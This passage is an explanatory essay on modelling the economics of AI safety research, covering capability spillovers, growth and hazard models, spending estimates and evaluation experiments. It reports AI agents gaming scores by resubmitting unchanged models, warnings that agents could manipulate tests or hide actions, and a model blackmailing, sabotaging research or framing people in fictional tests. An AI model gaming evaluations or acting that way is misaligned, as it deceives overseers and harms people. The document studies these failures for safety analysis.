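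### When safety research also speeds up AI development

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, a side effect that economists call a spillover. For example, a technique that gets a system to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful for research.

In Gan's model, the speed of development rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. Suppose a unit of computing power used for safety research advances capability half as much as a unit used for capability research. Moving 10 percent of all computing power from customers to safety then speeds up development by about 5 percent, whereas without spillovers it would have no effect. Taking the 10 percent from capability research slows development by 5 percent, compared with 11 percent without spillovers.

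Spillovers therefore bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time for safety knowledge to build up. They also bring customers better services sooner, so a given amount of safety research means giving up less in services. A regulator who knew about the spillovers could respond to this smaller loss by requiring more safety research.

Gan compares 13 versions of the safety technology to measure how much risk a regulator adds by choosing fixed shares of computing power without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions without spillovers, the regulator's choice leaves risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would achieve with fixed shares. With spillovers, the gap is as large as 5.9 points. The regulator could close that gap by finding out whether spillovers exist, but not by finding out whether safety research is weak.

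That comparison covers only the choice between rules. The productivity of safety research still determines how much danger remains. If the research is weak, its results fade, and it also advances capability, the chosen rule leaves a 98 percent risk of catastrophe.

Spillovers also make safety spending harder to measure. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, but according to Gan the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. If staff can label the same project as either safety or capability research, a required safety share may lead them to relabel projects more than to change their research.

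### Whether faster growth lowers the risk

Much of Gan's case for safety research depends on giving knowledge time to accumulate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological growth can lower the total risk, which seems to contradict Gan's argument.

Their argument starts from how long society spends at each level of technology. Suppose the hazard at some level is 0.1 percent a year. If society stays there for ten years, it adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. If technology advances twice as fast, society leaves after five years and adds only 0.005. The same holds at every level, so faster growth lowers the cumulative hazard, provided technology or policy eventually makes the world safe. If the world never becomes safe, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances.

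In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that also lets richer societies pay more for safety, a sudden jump in technology equivalent to ten years of growth raises the chance of long-term survival only from about 65 to 65.7 percent. The gain is small because the hazard during the skipped decade is only 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year.

The result is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from technology that already exists. If society will run 100 risky experiments and each has the same chance of disaster, the total risk is the same whether it runs them over 10 years or 20. If experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, speeding up can raise the risk. According to a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the growth rate with the lowest risk may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries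 any risk. This rate may easily be high, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 abstract.

The two models differ mainly in how society becomes safer. Growiec and Prettner point out that Aschenbrenner's early draft had a stock of safety goods. In the later model, however, people can immediately change how much they give up for safety, so safety never lags behind faster growth. In Gan's model, a developer can speed up capability research, but safety knowledge still takes months to accumulate.

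Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example of this kind, in which the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)². Here A is the level of technology, and protection improves only with time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard approaches 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard rises without limit and a catastrophe is certain. Their main result concerns speeding up all technologies together, including protective ones, which is different from a race to build more capable AI.

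Gan's calculations also show that slowing down can raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. An early 12-month pause, however, lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even without any learning, because computing power keeps growing and the developer later moves through the dangerous stages faster. The pause would no longer lower the risk if faster progress made each step much more dangerous.

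Whether slowing capability research helps therefore depends on how productive safety research is. Gan finds that a slightly slower pace lowers the hazard if safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as in the scenario, and raises it otherwise. At this threshold, safety research removes about 1.4 percent of later hazard a month at the usual safety share. Nobody knows whether safety research is that productive, but the threshold is far below the 57 percent that the regulator needs to promise both the ceiling and the deadline.

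### How the timing differs from climate policy

In the climate models, early abatement can make later abatement cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the later cuts. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard itself, so once researchers have found a method, it protects later systems at no further cost. This makes the case for starting early stronger than in climate policy, and perhaps too strong. If developers have to run expensive tests on every new system, they pay part of the cost of safety again each time, just as a cement works pays every year to capture its carbon dioxide.

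A country that learns by doing when it installs solar panels also cuts emissions, but an AI developer that learns from systems in use has to accept the hazard of using them. Learning from deployment is therefore safest while the systems are weak, although developers may learn less from weak systems about the dangers of strong ones.

Discounting is a major reason to postpone emissions cuts, but it hardly matters over the scenario's 18 months. At the 3 percent yearly rate in Gan's model, a service at the end of the scenario is worth only about 4 percent less than the same service at the start. The growing usefulness of AI to customers has a much larger effect on timing.

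Late action is difficult in both fields. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. A developer that waited until then and put all its computing power into safety research could halve the hazard only about once in that time. Under a one-period function, the developer could instead get all of the protection when the danger arrived.

Gan also explains that some growth models favour later safety spending because people value extra consumption less as they get richer. Gan's service budget instead gives each unit of service the same weight at every date, apart from discounting, and the danger ends when development ends. Rising incomes could be a good reason to spend more later over a few decades of economic growth, but a much weaker one over an 18-month period in which the danger peaks at the end.

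## Putting numbers on what safety spending buys

Climate modellers can check at least the low end of an abatement cost curve, because governments count emissions and companies pay carbon prices. AI modellers have rough figures for what developers spend on safety, but they have not measured how much hazard that spending removes. Instead, they use assumptions, forecasters' judgments or experiments on existing systems.

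### Assuming an answer

Jones runs 10 million simulations. Each one draws a value from every range below, with all values in a range equally likely, and then calculates the best safety budget for those values.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
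| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year across the simulations. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. If the chance of extinction can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget is zero in only 13 percent of simulations.

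These simulations use Jones's equation, which counts only one year of cost. The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Recalculating how often this happens with the same equation also gives 33 percent of cases. Counting every year of cost raises the share to about 85 percent, or to about 50 percent if the risk can reach 10 percent.

The results also depend on how the draws are spread. Drawing the share of removable risk that one year's GDP would remove evenly from 0 to 99 percent assumes about an even chance that the share is at least half, so it is not a neutral way to represent ignorance. An economist who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might consider 0.1 to 1 percent as likely as 1 to 10 percent. With everything else at the baseline, Jones's equation recommends spending nothing if the share is below 15 percent. That is true of 15 percent of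 Jones's even draws, but of 73 percent if the draws cover 0.1 to 99 percent with equal weight on each order of magnitude, and no data favour either choice.

Jones's simulations also draw the size of the risk separately from the difficulty of removing it. The two may go together, since a very dangerous AI system could also be very hard to make safe. High risks would then justify less spending than they do in the simulations.

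Each simulation finds the best budget for someone who already knows the true values, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the 8.1 percent average is not a recommended budget. With Jones's equation and ranges, the single budget with the highest expected value is about 11 percent of GDP. If every year of cost is counted, the best single budget is zero, or about 4 percent if the risk can reach 10 percent.

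Jones also makes a more cautious calculation, which assumes that 1 percent more safety spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its level. In his baseline solution, the effect is 27 times as large. The cautious assumption gives a budget of 1.8 percent of GDP a year, or about 0.18 percent when the calculation counts ten years of cost. In his August 2025 slides, Jones concludes that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

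His comparison with Covid-19 doesn't help to choose between these values. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. This suggests people will pay a lot for safety, but it doesn't show how much safety a dollar of AI research buys.

### Fitting a forecaster's judgment

Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which a 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The group calls its proposals tentative.

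A risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a risk of 40 percent to 0.511. The year-long pause adds about 0.018 because the first system stays in use. Research therefore has to lower the later hazard to 0.493, or about 36 percent of its original level. Cutting the remaining hazard by 8.3 percent each month for twelve months achieves this.

The 8.3 percent figure follows from two forecasts and an assumption about the pause, so it adds no separate evidence about safety research. Gan also reruns the scenario with lower starting risks, assuming the pause cuts the hazard by the same proportion.

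| Risk at full speed | Risk with the pause | Fall in risk from one 8.3% cut in hazard (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.4 |

In this exercise, a lower starting risk makes each month of research less valuable but doesn't change the productivity of research. A different assumption about how much the pause helps would change that productivity.

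Replacing one forecast with another can also change what is being predicted. Gan cites a 25 percent forecast from the group Samotsvety, but it covers an AI takeover at any time before 2100, while the 75 percent covers 18 months of very fast progress.

Someone who forecasts a 75 percent risk presumably also has some view of how well safety research will work. Suppose a modeller halves the assumed productivity of that research. The modeller can leave the assumed danger of the systems unchanged, which raises the risk at full speed to 94 percent, or keep the risk at 75 percent by assuming that the systems are less dangerous. This choice can reverse the estimated effect of a policy. Gan's limit on the monthly hazard lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent in the first case but raises it from 75 to 82 percent in the second.

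### Experiments on current systems

Experiments can measure what safety work costs and what it achieves, at least on tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure in small AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to fulfil harmful requests).

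Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes at a time and received a score. Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, and the score was the geometric mean of three to five tests. A geometric mean penalises uneven progress, so closing 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 1 percent on a third gives a score of only 20 percent.

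For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

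An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips used to train the small models. In the paper's comparison runs on sycophancy, such a team closed roughly a quarter of the gap. With more results like this, a modeller could draw a cost curve for test scores.

That curve should also include the cost of checking the work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent that tried harder to win could manipulate the tests or hide what it had done.

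Much safety research has no score for an agent to improve, so someone has to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. Ten safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance.

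The human figure is for pairs with a clear favourite. Baig and colleagues found that when all judgments made before discussion were counted, not just the confident ones, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time on proposals that addressed the same question.

Such disagreement affects the shape of a cost curve. A convex curve assumes that funders buy the cheapest reductions first, so they have to know which ones are cheap. Suppose the town in the soot example cannot tell the five measures apart. The first one it picks has an expected cost of 62 dollars a ton, more than the 50 dollars of damage prevented. The town would do best to remove nothing, even though three of the measures are worth buying. Better judgment about projects could therefore make safety cheaper even if the research did not improve.

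### A lower failure rate is not a lower hazard

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how a test score can mislead. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15 percent. Training it on examples that also contained careful ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as many of those examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

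Yet training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved the audit results. Someone who saw only the test scores would have considered the two methods equally safe.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Similarly, if the town measured soot at only one of the factory's chimneys, a filter on that chimney would bring the reading close to zero while the others kept smoking.

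To turn a failure rate into a hazard, a modeller has to know how much of the danger comes from the behaviour in the test. Let c be that share, r the cut in tested failures and g the cut in all other dangerous failures. If each kind of failure contributes to the hazard in proportion to how often it happens, then

cut in hazard = c × r + (1 − c) × g

When the failure rate falls from 22 to 1 percent, r is about 95 percent. The table shows how this changes the hazard if the training has no effect on other failures, and if its effect on them is half as large.

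| Share of hazard from tested failures | Cut in hazard if other failures do not change | Cut in hazard if other failures fall half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 48% | 71% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |

If tests cover only a small part of the danger, the benefit of safety training depends almost entirely on whether it carries over to other situations. Audits that differ from the training cases provide some evidence of whether it does, but they can't cover situations nobody has thought of.

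The hazard also depends on how much people use the systems. If use doubles every six months, as computing power does in Gan's scenario, the growth offsets a 22-fold fall in the failure rate after about 27 months. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out. About one in twenty systems with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent would pass 1,000 tests in a row. With a million uses a month, such a system would fail about 3,000 times.

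Finally, a modeller has to know how often a failure leads to catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues write that AI models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. So there are no catastrophes to compare with test scores, and modellers have to estimate the link by reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from information about earlier ones. Records of near misses over several generations would also help.

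### What developers spend now

Figures for current spending are rough, and most measure computing power instead of money. Gan assumes that safety gets 5 percent of all computing power, whereas Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent excludes computing power used to serve customers.

Commitments and proposals have been higher. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023 and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20 percent of today's total will be 5 percent of the total in a year.

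Estimates in dollars are weaker still. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a pseudonymous forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts the shortfall at a factor of more than 1,000. It compares spending with Jones's recommendations, which it converts to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. Actual spending would then be below $290 million using the low figure, or below $1.5 billion using the high one. The post should carry little weight, partly because its upper figure is too low for the 8 percent of GDP it is supposed to represent.

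Even if we knew the exact total spent, we would not know what the next dollar buys, because Jones's curve and the DICE-type curve differ by more than a factor of 100 at budgets of this size.

### A checklist for the modeller

The examples below use Jones's curve with a 5 percent risk of extinction and count all ten years of cost.

1. Say whether each number is an assumption, a judgment or a measurement. For a judgment, give the event and period it covers, and say whether it already allows for safety research. For a measurement, say what connects it to the hazard.

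2. State the price of the first and last unit in terms that readers can compare with other spending. In the example, the first unit of safety costs about $3.2 million per expected life saved. The last unit in the best budget costs about $5.8 million. If the risk is only 1 percent, the first unit costs about $16 million, well above the $6.8 million at which Jones's method values a life lost in ten years.

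3. Repeat the calculation with a second functional form that agrees with the first at one point. Replacing Jones's curve with the DICE-type curve nearly halves the best budget in the example, and at a risk of 2 percent it changes the advice from spending nothing to spending something.

4. Choose one budget that does best on average across the uncertain values. The average of the best budgets for each set of values can be very different.

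5. Report which parameter decides the answer. One way is to change each parameter by itself until the recommendation changes, then ask whether the evidence rules out that value.

| Parameter | Value in the example | Value at which the best budget falls to zero | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without safety spending | 5% | 2.4% | 0 to 2%, or 0 to 10% |
| Share of risk that spending can remove | 50% | 24% | 0 to 100% |
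| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 28% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $4.7 million | $5 million to $15 million |

No value of a life in Jones's range is low enough by itself to bring the budget to zero, but each of the other three parameters can do so. In this example, better evidence about the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it would therefore be more useful than a more precise value of a life.
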